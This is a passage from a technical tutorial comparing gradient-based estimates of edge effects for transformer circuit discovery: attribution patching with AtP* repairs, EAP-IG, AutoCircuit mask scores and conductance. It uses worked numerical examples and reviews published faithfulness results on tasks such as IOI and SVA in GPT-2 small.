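Hanna and colleagues do not establish whether saturation, curvature or cancellation caused the low score. Attribution patching had already done poorly on the first MLP in Nanda's node-level tests, and its scores for MLPs can be poor elsewhere too. On IOI in GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found in *RelP* a correlation of only 0.006 between attribution patching's scores for MLP outputs and their exact effects. The Docstring outliers also included edges from the embeddings, but EAP overstated those, so the type of edge does not show whether EAP will overstate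 or understate its effect. In GPT-2 XL and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, the complete failure on SVA seems to disappear, although Hanna and colleagues did not test very small circuits in those models.

### The repairs in AtP*

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP*, a modified form of attribution patching, to address saturated attention and cancellation separately.

For saturation, it recomputes the attention softmax with the patched query or key and uses a gradient only for the rest of the model. The score becomes

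(patched attention weights − clean attention weights) · gradient at the clean attention weights

In the two-position example above, this "QK fix" replaces the linear estimate of 0.015 with the true drop of 0.498. Recomputing the softmax separately for every key would take a lot of compute on long prompts. But changing one key leaves the ratios between all the other attention weights unchanged, and with this shortcut the fix for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two forward passes.

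To address cancellation, AtP* uses GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and then averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. If the dropped layer carries one of two opposing effects, it no longer cancels the other in that pass's score.

Take the node with a direct effect of −10 and an estimated indirect effect of +9.9, in a model with 12 layers. Dropping the layer that carries the indirect effect gives a score of size 10. Dropping the node's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.1. GradDrop divides the sum by 11, because the node's own layer never contributes:

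(10 + 0 + 10 × 0.1) / 11 = 1

The plain score was 0.1. The new score matches the size of the exact effect only by coincidence in this example. GradDrop is meant to keep such a node from ranking near the bottom, not to estimate its effect. It needs as many backward passes as the model has layers, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the work.

Kramár and colleagues tested the repairs on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For attention components on a factual-recall prompt in the largest model, most of the improvement came from the QK fix. GradDrop helped most with the neurons that plain attribution patching had missed by the widest margin. Its benefit shrank when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation rarely affects the same component on all of them. They therefore recommend full AtP* for a single prompt pair. Over a whole dataset, they recommend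 only the QK fix for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

These tests measured how well the methods rank nodes, so they are weak evidence about the accuracy of edge scores. For edges, Kramár and colleagues propose keeping the QK fix and adding a similar one for MLPs, which estimates the activation function's input linearly and then recomputes the function. They leave out GradDrop because separate scores for the edges leaving a node can already expose opposing paths. They calculated how much compute this version needs but did not test its accuracy. For an edge into a query or key, the QK fix multiplies the compute for the dot product by about (T + 1)/2 on a short prompt of T tokens, or 10.5 for 20 tokens.

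The QK fix and the MLP fix correct only the first non-linear step after the patch. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises further downstream, where neither fix applies.

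## Averaging gradients between two inputs: EAP-IG

AtP* corrects particular operations inside the model, whereas edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages gradients from several points between the clean and the corrupted prompt. A near-zero gradient around the clean prompt therefore no longer determines the score. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP-IG in 2024, adapting a method already used to explain the predictions of image and text classifiers.

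### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced that method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) to divide a network's prediction among its input features, such as the pixels of an image. Multiplying each feature by its gradient can give zero credit to a feature that alone changes the prediction. Their example is equivalent to min(x, 1) from the previous section, with the same two inputs, 0 and 2.

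Their remedy starts from a baseline x′, an input on which the prediction is neutral, such as a black image or a text whose embeddings are all zero. It moves from the baseline to the actual input x in a straight line and averages the gradient of the output F along the way. The integrated gradient of feature i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

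Integrated gradients have a property called completeness, which means the scores of all features add up to F(x) − F(x′). By the chain rule, F changes along the line at a rate equal to the sum of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ over all features, and integrating this rate gives the total change. The min(x, 1) example has only one feature, so its score must be the whole change of 1.

With several features, the path determines how much credit each one gets. Take min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line, x₁ is the smaller value, so only its gradient is nonzero and it gets all the credit. If the features change one after the other, the minimum stays at 0 until the second one moves, so that feature gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one of these results "somewhat subjective". They prove that the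 straight line is the only single path that always gives equal credit to interchangeable features with equal values, but every path satisfies completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that completeness is a theorem about the method and holds for any model. Completeness is therefore not evidence that the scores correctly describe a particular model's mechanism.

### The EAP-IG score

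Hanna and colleagues noticed that EAP has nearly the same form as the gradient method that integrated gradients improved on. Both methods multiply a difference from a baseline by a single gradient, taken at the actual input. The researchers therefore replaced EAP's gradient with an average of gradients between the two inputs.

Let e be the embeddings of the clean prompt and e′ those of the corrupted prompt. For any α between 0 and 1, the blend

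e(α) = e′ + α(e − e′)

is the corrupted prompt at α = 0 and the clean prompt at α = 1. In the IOI example, the position of the second "John" holds 60% of the embedding of "John" plus 40% of the embedding of "Sally" at α = 0.6. No text produces this vector, but the model can still process it.

Write g(v, α) for the gradient of the metric at v's input when the model runs on e(α). With m steps, the score is

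score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · [g(v, 1/m) + g(v, 2/m) + … + g(v, 1)] / m

The difference in u's output is the same as in EAP. With m = 1, only the clean gradient g(v, 1) remains, so the formula is plain EAP. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, calls this version EAP-IG-inputs to distinguish it from EAP-IG-activations, which interpolates internal activations one layer at a time.

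The algorithm changes only the gradient step of EAP:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and store every node's output z′(u).
2. For each k from 1 to m, run the model on the blend e(k/m), compute the metric and run a backward pass. Add the gradient at every destination to a running total.
3. At k = m the blend is the clean prompt, so store the outputs z(u) from that run.
4. Divide the totals by m and compute the dot product for every edge.
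5. Repeat for the other prompt pairs, then average and rank the scores as in EAP.

With m steps, EAP-IG takes m + 1 forward passes and m backward passes per prompt pair. Hanna and colleagues use m = 5, which takes the equivalent of 16 forward passes, compared with 4 for EAP. They describe EAP-IG as m times slower than EAP in theory. On GPT-2 small, five steps still take about 2,000 times less compute than patching every edge.

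Completeness also holds in EAP-IG for the edges that leave the embeddings. A change in the embeddings reaches the output through these edges, so the gradients at their far ends add up to the full gradient with respect to the embeddings. As m grows, the sum of the edges' signed scores therefore approaches the metric on the corrupted prompt minus the metric on the clean one. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this difference is 0.03 − 3.80 = −3.77.

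Other nodes have no such guarantee. Unlike the embeddings, a head's output does not generally move in a straight line, and the gradients come from runs in which the rest of the model changes too. So even with infinitely many steps, an EAP-IG score only estimates the effect of patching a single edge.

### Which points to sample

The saturated example from the previous section shows how much averaging helps and how much the result depends on which points are used. In that example, the metric min(a, 1) had an exact effect of −1 and an EAP score of 0. Suppose that a = 2α, so a moves from 0 to 2 as the blend α goes from 0 to 1. The metric's slope with respect to a is 1 while a is below 1, and 0 above it.

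| Sampling points | Values of a | Slopes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five, including the clean end | 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −2 × 0.4 = −0.8 |
| Five, including the corrupted end | 0, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | −2 × 0.6 = −1.2 |
| Four midpoints | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | −2 × 0.5 = −1 |

The midpoint method divides the line into equal segments and takes the gradient at the middle of each. The result in the last row is exact partly by luck. With five midpoints, the third falls on the bend at a = 1, where the slope is undefined, and the score is −0.8 or −1.2 depending on whether the software sets the slope there to 0 or 1.

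The first two rows share four of their five points. The fifth is the clean end in one row and the corrupted end in the other. Their scores therefore differ by one fifth of the difference between the single-gradient scores at the two ends. Here those scores are 0 and −2, so the gap is 0.4. The gap is largest for edges whose gradient changes most between the two prompts, including the saturated edges whose scores EAP-IG is meant to correct.

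Published implementations use all three rules. Hanna and colleagues include the clean end but not the corrupted one, and *Beyond Patching* gives the same formula. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, also take five steps but include the corrupted end instead of the clean one. So EAP-IG with m = 5 can give different scores depending on the implementation.

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, use ten midpoints. They study steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to make it refuse or comply with requests, and they interpolate between the unsteered and the steered activations. They note that the midpoint rule needs no extra passes and that its error shrinks with the square of the number of steps. If the gradient varies smoothly, doubling the steps thus cuts the error to about a quarter, whereas it only halves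 the error of a rule that includes one end. Their main text gives the original formula, which includes the clean end, and only the appendix gives the midpoints, so a printed formula may not match what the program computed.

### The six-task experiment

Hanna and colleagues tested EAP-IG on six tasks in GPT-2 small, chosen to be simple enough for that model. Besides IOI, SVA and Greater-Than, they used three others:

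- In Gender-Bias, the prompt is a sentence such as "The nurse said that", and the metric is the logit of the stereotyped pronoun ("she") minus the logit of the other one ("he"). The corrupted prompt replaces "nurse" with "man", or a male-stereotyped profession with "woman".
- In Capital–Country, the prompt "Tirana, the capital of" should lead to "Albania". The corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia, and the metric is the logit difference between the two countries.
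- In Hypernymy, the model must name the category of a word, as in "diamonds, and other", which should continue with "gems" or "gemstones". The corrupted prompt uses a word from another category, such as "cars". The metric is the probability difference between right and wrong categories.

The datasets ranged from 190 prompts for Capital–Country to 2,000 for SVA. Hypernymy is hard for a small model, so Hanna and colleagues kept only the 198 prompts on which GPT-2 small had a probability difference of at least 0.1.

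For each task, they scored all 32,491 edges with EAP, five-step EAP-IG and exact activation patching. They then built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges from each set of scores, or up to 2,000 if none of those was faithful, and measured normalised faithfulness. Exact patching shows how good the circuits would be if the scores had no approximation error.

| Task | EAP-IG compared with EAP | EAP-IG compared with exact patching |
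|---|---|---|
| IOI | similar; both level off at about 0.6 | much worse; patching soon passes 0.8 |
| Gender-Bias | similar; both pass 0.8 | somewhat worse up to 500 edges |
| Greater-Than | better by about 0.1 in small circuits | no clear winner |
| Capital–Country | better by at least 0.2 at every size | no clear winner |
| SVA | far better; EAP fails completely below 1,000 edges | both avoid EAP's failure |
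| Hypernymy | far better, and the gap grows with size | better when EAP-IG uses KL divergence |

EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's on every task. On SVA, much of the difference arises because EAP missed an edge into the first MLP that EAP-IG scored highly. On Capital–Country, GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 6.12 on clean prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones, so a 0.2 gap in faithfulness corresponds to a gap of about 2.6 in logit difference.

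The Gender-Bias scores overstate how much of the bias a circuit reproduces. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 0.88 on the clean prompts and −3.22 on the corrupted ones. A circuit with no preference for either pronoun would have a logit difference of 0 and a faithfulness of 3.22 / 4.10, or 0.79. A circuit that scores 0.8 therefore has almost none of the bias it is supposed to explain.

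EAP-IG fails most clearly on IOI. Faithfulness there is 0.6, which corresponds to a logit difference of about 2.3, compared with 3.80 for the full model, and averaging the gradients did little to raise it. The gap to exact patching appeared when the metric was logit difference but not when it was KL divergence, so better gradients alone may not close it.

On the hypernymy task, exact patching, which scores edges one at a time, was not an upper limit on faithfulness either. EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit by 2,000 edges, and no circuit built from exact patching scores did as well. EAP's circuit of that size was only about halfway to full faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues suspect that the EAP-IG circuit may have left out heads that work against the right answer, which would raise its score but make it a worse description of the model.

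They also repeated the older test of overlap with hand-found circuits. For IOI, EAP-IG recovered the edges about as well as EAP, and for Greater-Than it recovered both nodes and edges better. But overlap is a poor indicator of whether a circuit works. The smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0. For Greater-Than, the corresponding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.51.

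The results held up in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia. Wherever the methods differed noticeably, EAP-IG's circuits were more faithful, and Hypernymy was again the hardest task. These replications are weaker evidence than the main experiment. Hanna and colleagues had no exact patching scores to compare with, and they tested faithfulness on only 100 prompts per task because running the circuits, rather than scoring the edges, was the bottleneck.

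### Why so few steps are enough

To choose the number of steps, m, Hanna and colleagues tried values of 2, 3, 5, 7, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 on IOI, Greater-Than and Gender-Bias. With two steps, the Greater-Than circuits were unfaithful, and the IOI results resembled those of plain EAP. With three or more, all the circuits were about equally faithful. The researchers chose five to leave a margin.

The choice of tasks limits what this test can show. EAP-IG had little advantage over EAP on IOI and Gender-Bias, so using too few steps could do little harm. The test did not include Capital–Country, SVA or Hypernymy, where averaging made the most difference.

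Three to five steps is surprisingly few compared with the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend to bring the sum within 5% of the integral. Hanna and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that finding a good circuit may not require an accurate integral, since EAP-IG's scores differ considerably from the exact effects even when its circuits are faithful. The other is that the clean and corrupted prompts are probably close together. A photograph and a black image differ in nearly every pixel, whereas these prompts may differ in one word, so the gradient probably changes less between them.

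The step test cannot distinguish the two explanations because it compared the faithfulness of the circuits, not the scores. If the prompts are close together, the scores should barely change between 5 and 50 steps. If accuracy does not matter, the scores could change a good deal with little effect on the circuit, for example because the error scales most of them by a similar factor and preserves their order.

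### Two gradients instead of five

If so few steps are enough, the points between the prompts may not be needed at all. Following a suggestion by Nanda, Hanna and colleagues tested a score that uses only the two real prompts:

score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · [g(v, 1) + g(v, 0)] / 2

This clean–corrupted average differs from two-step EAP-IG, which takes its gradients at the halfway blend and at the clean prompt. Five-step EAP-IG beat the clean–corrupted average only on SVA, and two-step EAP-IG did worse than both. The average takes two forward and two backward passes, equivalent to six forward passes, which is less than half the compute of five-step EAP-IG. It also avoids blended embeddings, which don't occur in ordinary use of the model.

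The error of a single gradient helps explain why averaging two can work so well. Let φ(t) be the metric when the model's state has moved a fraction t of the way from its clean to its corrupted value. The exact change is φ(1) − φ(0), and a single clean gradient estimates it as φ′(0). Zhang and Wang show that this estimate misses φ″/2 plus smaller terms. The gradient at the corrupted end has nearly the same error in the opposite direction, so the main errors cancel in the average.

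Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, derive what is left. They study activation patching of whole internal states and compare gradients taken at the ends of the path with gradients taken at its midpoint. To leading order, the errors are

average of the two ends: φ‴/12

one gradient at the midpoint: −φ‴/24

These are the trapezoid rule and the midpoint rule for approximating an integral. Both are exact when the gradient changes at a constant rate. Adding one third of the trapezoid estimate to two thirds of the midpoint estimate gives Simpson's rule, which also cancels the third-order error.

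When EAP-IG with m steps includes the clean end, its sampling points lie closer to the clean prompt on average, so 1/m of EAP's main, second-order error remains. Half of that error remains with two steps and a fifth with five, which fits the poor results of two-step EAP-IG.

In the query–key example from the previous section, the true change is 180 as the input falls from 3 to 0, but the single-gradient estimate is 360. The slope is 120 at the clean end and 0 at the other end, so averaging the two gives 60 and an exact estimate of 60 × 3 = 180. Five steps that include the clean end but not the other end give slopes of 24, 48, 72, 96 and 120. Their average is 72 and the estimate is 216, so two gradients can give a more accurate estimate than five.

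They can also do much worse. For 1 − e^(−5x), also from the previous section, the slopes at the two ends are 5 and 0.034. Their average is about 2.5, but the true change is 0.993. The next table gives each estimate as a multiple of the true change, so an exact estimate is 1.

| Gradients used | min(a, 1), from 2 to 0 | Query × key, from 3 to 0 | 1 − e^(−5x), from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean end only (EAP) | 0 | 2.00 | 0.03 |
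| Five, including the clean end | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.58 |
| Five, including the corrupted end | 1.20 | 0.80 | 1.58 |
| Four midpoints | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Average of the two ends | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.53 |

The midpoints do best overall in these examples. The average of the two ends fails when nearly all the change happens close to one prompt. Something similar may have happened on SVA, the only task on which five-step EAP-IG was better, but Hanna and colleagues do not establish why.

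The error formulas also apply less directly to single edges than to whole states. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove their result for states that together determine the output, such as all token positions in one layer, and note that it does not hold for only some of those positions. A single edge carries even less of the computation. Patching it leaves the rest of the model clean, but the gradient at the corrupted end comes from a run in which everything has changed. Some of the second-order error can therefore remain. The cancellation plausibly explains the good results on five tasks, but it does not prove that two gradients are enough.

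The same analysis suggests a way to get this average from plain EAP. Tanyel and Ayvaz use test sets that contain every prompt pair in both orders. Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts reverses the sign of the difference in u's output and, with a metric such as the logit difference between two countries, the sign of the metric too. The two reversals cancel, so the second EAP score is the original difference multiplied by the gradient at the other prompt. The signed mean of the two scores is therefore exactly the clean–corrupted average. Taking absolute values before averaging, as Syed and colleagues do, would prevent the errors from cancelling.

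## Interpolating inputs or activations, and what each path measures

EAP-IG averages gradients while the whole prompt changes, but the exact effect of an edge comes from changing that edge alone. A path can match this exact experiment by running the clean prompt and moving u's contribution to v's input from z(u) to z′(u) in small steps, leaving every other edge clean. Multiplying each step by the gradient at that point and adding the products gives the edge's exact effect. However, this takes more compute than patching the edge directly, because it needs several runs per edge instead of one.

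Practical methods use the same path for many edges. Some interpolate the input embeddings, while others interpolate activations inside the model. Because the paths differ, two methods can give the same edge different scores even with infinitely many steps.

### Four scores

EAP-IG-inputs is the m-step score from the previous section, where g(v, α) is the gradient at v's input on the blended prompt e(α):

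score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · average of g(v, k/m) over k = 1, …, m

EAP-IG-activations keeps the clean prompt and blends u's output directly. Let h(v, α) be the gradient at v's input when u outputs z′(u) + α(z(u) − z′(u)). The score is

score(u → v) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · average of h(v, k/m) over k = 1, …, m

The idea comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, though this edge formula is an adaptation by Hanna and colleagues.

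The third score belongs to AutoCircuit, a software library that Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, released for patching edges quickly. The library gives every edge a mask, a number between 0 and 1. According to AutoCircuit's *4) How it Works*, the mask interpolates between the edge's value in the current run and its patched value. To score edges, the program sets all the masks to 0, then to 1/m, and so on up to 1, and adds up the gradients with respect to each mask:

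score(u → v) = sum of (z′(u) − y(u, k)) · q(v, k) over k = 0, …, m

Here y(u, k) is u's output when every mask is k/m, and q(v, k) is the gradient at v's input in the same run. The announcement post, *how to do patching fast*, derives the case where all masks are 0. In that case, y(u, 0) is the clean output, q(v, 0) is the clean gradient, and the score is plain EAP.

The fourth score uses conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, describe as the flow of attribution through a hidden unit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, apply it to edges and call the method conductance-based EAP (CEAP). It uses the same blended prompts as EAP-IG-inputs, but multiplies each gradient by the change in u's output during that step:

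score(u → v) = sum of (z(u, k + 1) − z(u, k)) · g(v, k/m) over k = 0, …, m − 1

where z(u, k) is u's output on the blend e(k/m). CEAP measures the change from corrupted to clean, so its signs are the reverse of EAP's. The ranking uses absolute values and is unaffected.

The methods differ in compute mainly because EAP-IG-activations needs a separate set of m runs for each group of nodes that do not feed into one another. Blending one node's output changes everything downstream, so blending a later node in the same run would disturb the first node's gradient. In GPT-2 small, the nodes form 25 groups: the embeddings, 12 sets of attention heads and 12 MLPs.

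| Score | What moves along the path | Forward passes | Backward passes | Total for m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | embeddings | m + 1 | m | 16 |
| EAP-IG-activations | outputs of one group at a time | 25m + 2 | 25m | 377 |
| AutoCircuit | masks on all edges | m + 2 | m + 1 | 19 |
| CEAP | embeddings | m + 1 | m | 16 |

The totals are for one prompt pair in GPT-2 small and count a backward pass as two forward passes. EAP-IG-activations takes about 24 times the compute of EAP-IG-inputs, but about a ninetieth of what patching all 32,491 edges would take. GPT-2 XL has 97 groups, so EAP-IG-activations takes about 90 times the compute of EAP-IG-inputs in that model. Marks and colleagues accepted the extra compute because their model, Pythia-70M, is small.

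CEAP needs the same number of model runs as EAP-IG-inputs but slightly more arithmetic. The change in u's output differs from step to step, so the program must compute the dot products at every step instead of once at the end.

### Which activation moves

Hanna and colleagues describe the activation method in an appendix, but their description does not match their formula. They describe taking the gradient at v while v's own activations are a blend of its clean and corrupted outputs, whereas the formula blends u's output and takes the gradient at v's input.

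Read literally, the wording cannot score an edge. If the program fixes v's output, v's input no longer influences anything through v, so its gradient is zero. The wording does fit what Marks and colleagues actually define, which is a score for a node:

score(u) = (z′(u) − z(u)) · average gradient at u's output as that output moves from z′(u) to z(u)

Marks and colleagues use nodes that are features from sparse autoencoders, small networks that split an activation into many directions, each meant to be interpretable by itself. They use ten steps, including the corrupted end but not the clean one. Their printed formula adds the ten gradients without dividing by ten, which, taken literally, would make every score ten times too large. This matters more here than in EAP because they keep all nodes above a fixed threshold rather than the top k.

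*Sparse Feature Circuits* uses integrated gradients to choose nodes but a single gradient to score the edges between them. The edge score, given in the appendix, is the change in the upstream node u multiplied by the derivative of the downstream node with respect to u and by the gradient of the metric at the downstream node, with both derivatives taken at the clean values.

The choice of what to blend affects edge scores. Suppose u sends its output to two nodes, v and w, which pass it on unchanged, and the metric is v × w. Let u be 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean one. Corrupting either edge alone lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so each edge has an exact effect of size 1. If the program blends u's output, v and w change together. The gradient at v equals w, which averages ½ along the path, so each edge scores ½. If the program blends only v's input, w stays at 1, so the edge into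 v scores 1.

Hanna and colleagues' formula gives the first result. Its scores for all edges leaving u add up to the exact effect of patching u everywhere, which is 1 here, but a single edge's score may differ from the effect of patching that edge alone. If we interpolated v's input instead, the scores of all edges entering v would add up to the effect of replacing that whole input.

Interpolating a whole group of nodes in one run weakens the guarantee further. All the heads in a layer move together, so only their combined score is sure to match the effect of patching them together. Marks and colleagues write that nodes can share a run as long as none depends on another. That condition keeps each node's interpolated value correct, but a later layer can still multiply two of the nodes, and then each one's gradient depends on how far the other has moved.

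### Turning down every edge at once

Hanna and colleagues found AutoCircuit's score by reading its code, since Miller and colleagues' paper does not discuss it. They write the score as the full difference z′(u) − z(u) multiplied by an average gradient, and acknowledge that this formula is imprecise. The code instead uses the difference between the corrupted output and the *current* output, and this difference shrinks as the masks increase. When every mask is 1, all nodes except the embeddings already produce their corrupted outputs, so that step adds nothing to the scores of edges leaving those nodes.

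AutoCircuit's *Mask gradient* documentation describes an average over m samples, but the code loops over m + 1 settings and never divides by their number. This affects only the scale of the scores.

The result is a true path integral whose features are the masks rather than the activations. By completeness, the sum of all edge scores, divided by the number of settings, approaches the metric on the corrupted prompt minus the metric on the clean one. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this total would be −3.77 across the model's 32,491 edges.

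That sharing lowers the scores of edges on long routes. If three edges in a row carry a signal from the embeddings to the logits, and the signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting any of the edges removes the signal, so each has an exact effect of −1. With every mask at α, each edge passes on a fraction 1 − α of the signal and the metric is (1 − α)³. The gradient with respect to each mask is −(1 − α)², which averages to a score of −⅓. A single direct edge with the same exact effect would score −1, three times as large.

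### The total change is not enough

A subtler problem with EAP-IG-inputs is that it multiplies the total change in u's output by the average gradient, which treats the output as changing at a constant rate while the prompt changes. The embeddings do change at a constant rate, but the output of a head or MLP may barely change at first and then change quickly.

A simple example is the metric a² + 0.8b, where a = x² and b = x are separate branches driven by the same input x. The input runs from 0 on the corrupted prompt to 1 on the clean one. Corrupting a alone lowers the metric by 1 and corrupting b alone lowers it by 0.8, so the a branch matters more.

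For the first branch, the gradient with respect to a is 2a = 2x². Its average over the path is ⅔, and a changes by 1 in total, so EAP-IG-inputs gives

1 × ⅔ = 0.67

For the second, the gradient is 0.8 throughout, so the score is 0.8. The order is reversed, and more steps would not help because ⅔ is already the exact value of the integral.

Conductance multiplies the gradient at each point by how far a moves there. As x increases by a small amount dx, a increases by 2x dx, so the score is

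∫₀¹ 2x² × 2x dx = ∫₀¹ 4x³ dx = 1

The second branch still scores 0.8, and both scores now match the exact effects.

In general, conductance equals the EAP-IG-inputs score plus the covariance between the gradient and the activation's speed along the path (measuring both from corrupted to clean). Here the activation moves fastest near the clean end, where the gradient is also largest. EAP-IG-inputs doesn't account for this, so its score is too low. If either the speed or the gradient is constant, the covariance is zero and the two methods agree. They always agree on edges that leave the embeddings, if they use the same sampling points.

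The error can also go the other way. In a counterexample from Wu and colleagues, one branch's activation rises by ⅓, then by 1, then by ⅓ again over three equal stretches of the path. The metric has a slope of 1 with respect to the activation in the first and last stretches and is flat in the middle, so the branch's true effect is ⅓ + 0 + ⅓ = ⅔. EAP-IG-inputs multiplies the total rise of 5/3 by the average slope of ⅔ and gets 10/9. A second branch with a true effect of 1 scores 1, so the method again ranks the two branches in the wrong order. (The paper prints the scores as 10/3 and 3 because it drops a factor of ⅓ from both, which doesn't change the order.) Averaging gradients does not fix this form of saturation, because most of the rise happens where the metric is flat, but the formula treats the rise as even along the path.

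Conductance has its own error when the number of steps is small. CEAP uses the gradient from the start of each step, which is too low if the gradient is rising. In the first example with five steps, a takes the values 0, 0.04, 0.16, 0.36, 0.64 and 1, and CEAP gives

2 × (0 × 0.04 + 0.04 × 0.12 + 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.36 × 0.28 + 0.64 × 0.36) = 0.74

That is below 0.8, so five-step CEAP also gets the order wrong, and it takes seven steps to correct this. Five-step EAP-IG-inputs, in the version that includes the clean end, happens to give 0.88 and the correct order because its sampling error offsets part of its bias. Averaging the gradients at both ends of each step would make CEAP exact in this example and would require only one extra backward pass.

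Wu and colleagues avoid the issue by using 200 steps for both CEAP and EAP-IG in their GPT-2 and Pythia experiments. Each method then takes the equivalent of about 600 forward passes per prompt pair, instead of 16 at five steps. Their results do not show how CEAP performs at the five-step setting that made EAP-IG attractive.

### The order-preservation theorem

Wu and colleagues prove that conductance ranks such branches correctly in general. Their theorem concerns functions that are a sum of separate branches,

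F(x) = f₁(y₁(x)) + f₂(y₂(x)) + …

where each y is an activation that depends on the input. Corrupting one activation then changes F by exactly the change in its own branch. A score has "additive order preservation" if one branch gets a larger absolute score than another exactly when corrupting it has a larger effect.

On the path from corrupted to clean, the conductance of a branch adds up its gradient times the change in y. Because F is a sum, that gradient depends only on that branch, so the total is the branch's value at the end minus its value at the start, regardless of the path y takes in between. Conductance therefore equals the exact effect, and the order follows "almost by design", in the paper's words. The counterexample above proves the other half of the theorem, that the EAP-IG-inputs score lacks the property.

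The same argument applies to activation interpolation. It moves y in a straight line instead of along the curve y follows as the prompt changes, but the end points are the same, so it also recovers the exact effect of each branch. The theorem is therefore a reason to prefer conductance to EAP-IG-inputs, but not to EAP-IG-activations. Conductance's advantage over EAP-IG-activations is that it needs far fewer runs.

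Order preservation is also a weak requirement. Wu and colleagues point out that squaring every conductance score would preserve the order too, although their sum would no longer be meaningful.

The main limitation is the assumption that branches combine as a sum. Wu and colleagues defend it by arguing that transformers add their components' outputs in the residual stream, and that any way of mixing branches looks like a sum to first order. The first argument shows only that node outputs add up at v's input. Because v then applies an attention softmax or an MLP to the total, the nodes' effects on the metric need not add up. The second argument holds only for small changes, and patching often makes large ones.

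### When components interact

A product is the simplest case outside the theorem. Let the metric be a × b, with both a and b rising from 0 to 1 as the prompt changes. Corrupting either one alone lowers the metric from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of 1. Activation interpolation moves a while b stays at its clean value of 1, so the gradient is 1 throughout and a scores 1, as does b. Conductance moves both together. The gradient with respect to a is b, which rises from 0 to 1 along the path, and the score is

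∫₀¹ x dx = ½

for each. Besides the query–key products discussed earlier, every attention head multiplies attention weights by values.

Both answers are valid. The exact effects sum to 2, although the metric changes by only 1, because each factor gets full credit for a change that needs both. Conductance divides the change of 1 between the two factors.

But conductance can misrank components when some interact and others act separately. Suppose the metric is a × b + 0.8c, with all three rising from 0 to 1. The exact effect is 1 for a and b and 0.8 for c, so c ranks last. Conductance gives a and b ½ each and c 0.8, so c ranks first. The theorem excludes this kind of reversal for sums.

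Backup components show the opposite pattern. Let the metric be min(a + b, 1), so either a or b is enough to reach the maximum. Corrupting one of them has no effect, because the other still supplies 1. Activation interpolation, which keeps the other component clean, also gives 0. Conductance gives each of them ½, because both raise the metric during the first half of the path. If a circuit leaves out both components, the metric falls to 0, so the conductance scores are more useful here than the exact effects for choosing a circuit.

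The next table compares the sizes of the scores in all the examples, in the limit of many steps. The AutoCircuit scores are for the edge from each branch to the metric, assuming that x reaches the branch through a separate, masked edge.

| Score | a in a² + 0.8b, with a = x² | b in the same sum | a in a × b | a in min(a + b, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
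| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.67 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| AutoCircuit | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| CEAP | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The EAP-IG-activations row applies when the program interpolates the activations of a and b in separate runs. If a and b are heads in the same layer, the usual implementation interpolates both in the same run, and the last two entries become 0.5, the same as for conductance.

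Exact patching measures the effect of disabling one edge while the rest of the model works normally. Activation interpolation estimates the same quantity, and the estimate is exact when the interpolated node has a single outgoing edge and no other node is interpolated with it. Conductance measures how much of the total difference in output between the two prompts passes through an edge as the whole model shifts from one prompt to the other. AutoCircuit also divides up the total difference, but among all edges at once, as if they were all being gradually disconnected together.

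EAP-IG-inputs does not correspond exactly to any of these questions. Wu and colleagues treat it as an approximation to conductance, which is fair because the two methods use the same path and differ only in how they weight the gradients.

If every path from input to output crosses exactly one edge in a set, the conductance scores of that set also add up to the model's total change in the metric. In GPT-2 small, the 445 edges leaving the embeddings form one such set, and the 157 edges into the logits form another. On IOI, each set's scores should sum to 3.77 with enough steps. EAP-IG-inputs guarantees this only for the edges leaving the embeddings.

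Any gradient-based score also misses sudden jumps. Wu and colleagues raise this problem for some transformers that keep only their largest activations and set the rest to zero, so a small change can switch an activation on or off. Conductance measures the smooth changes between these jumps but not the jumps. The omission mattered little in these models, since the circuits they found were still close to fully faithful.

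### Faithfulness of the variants

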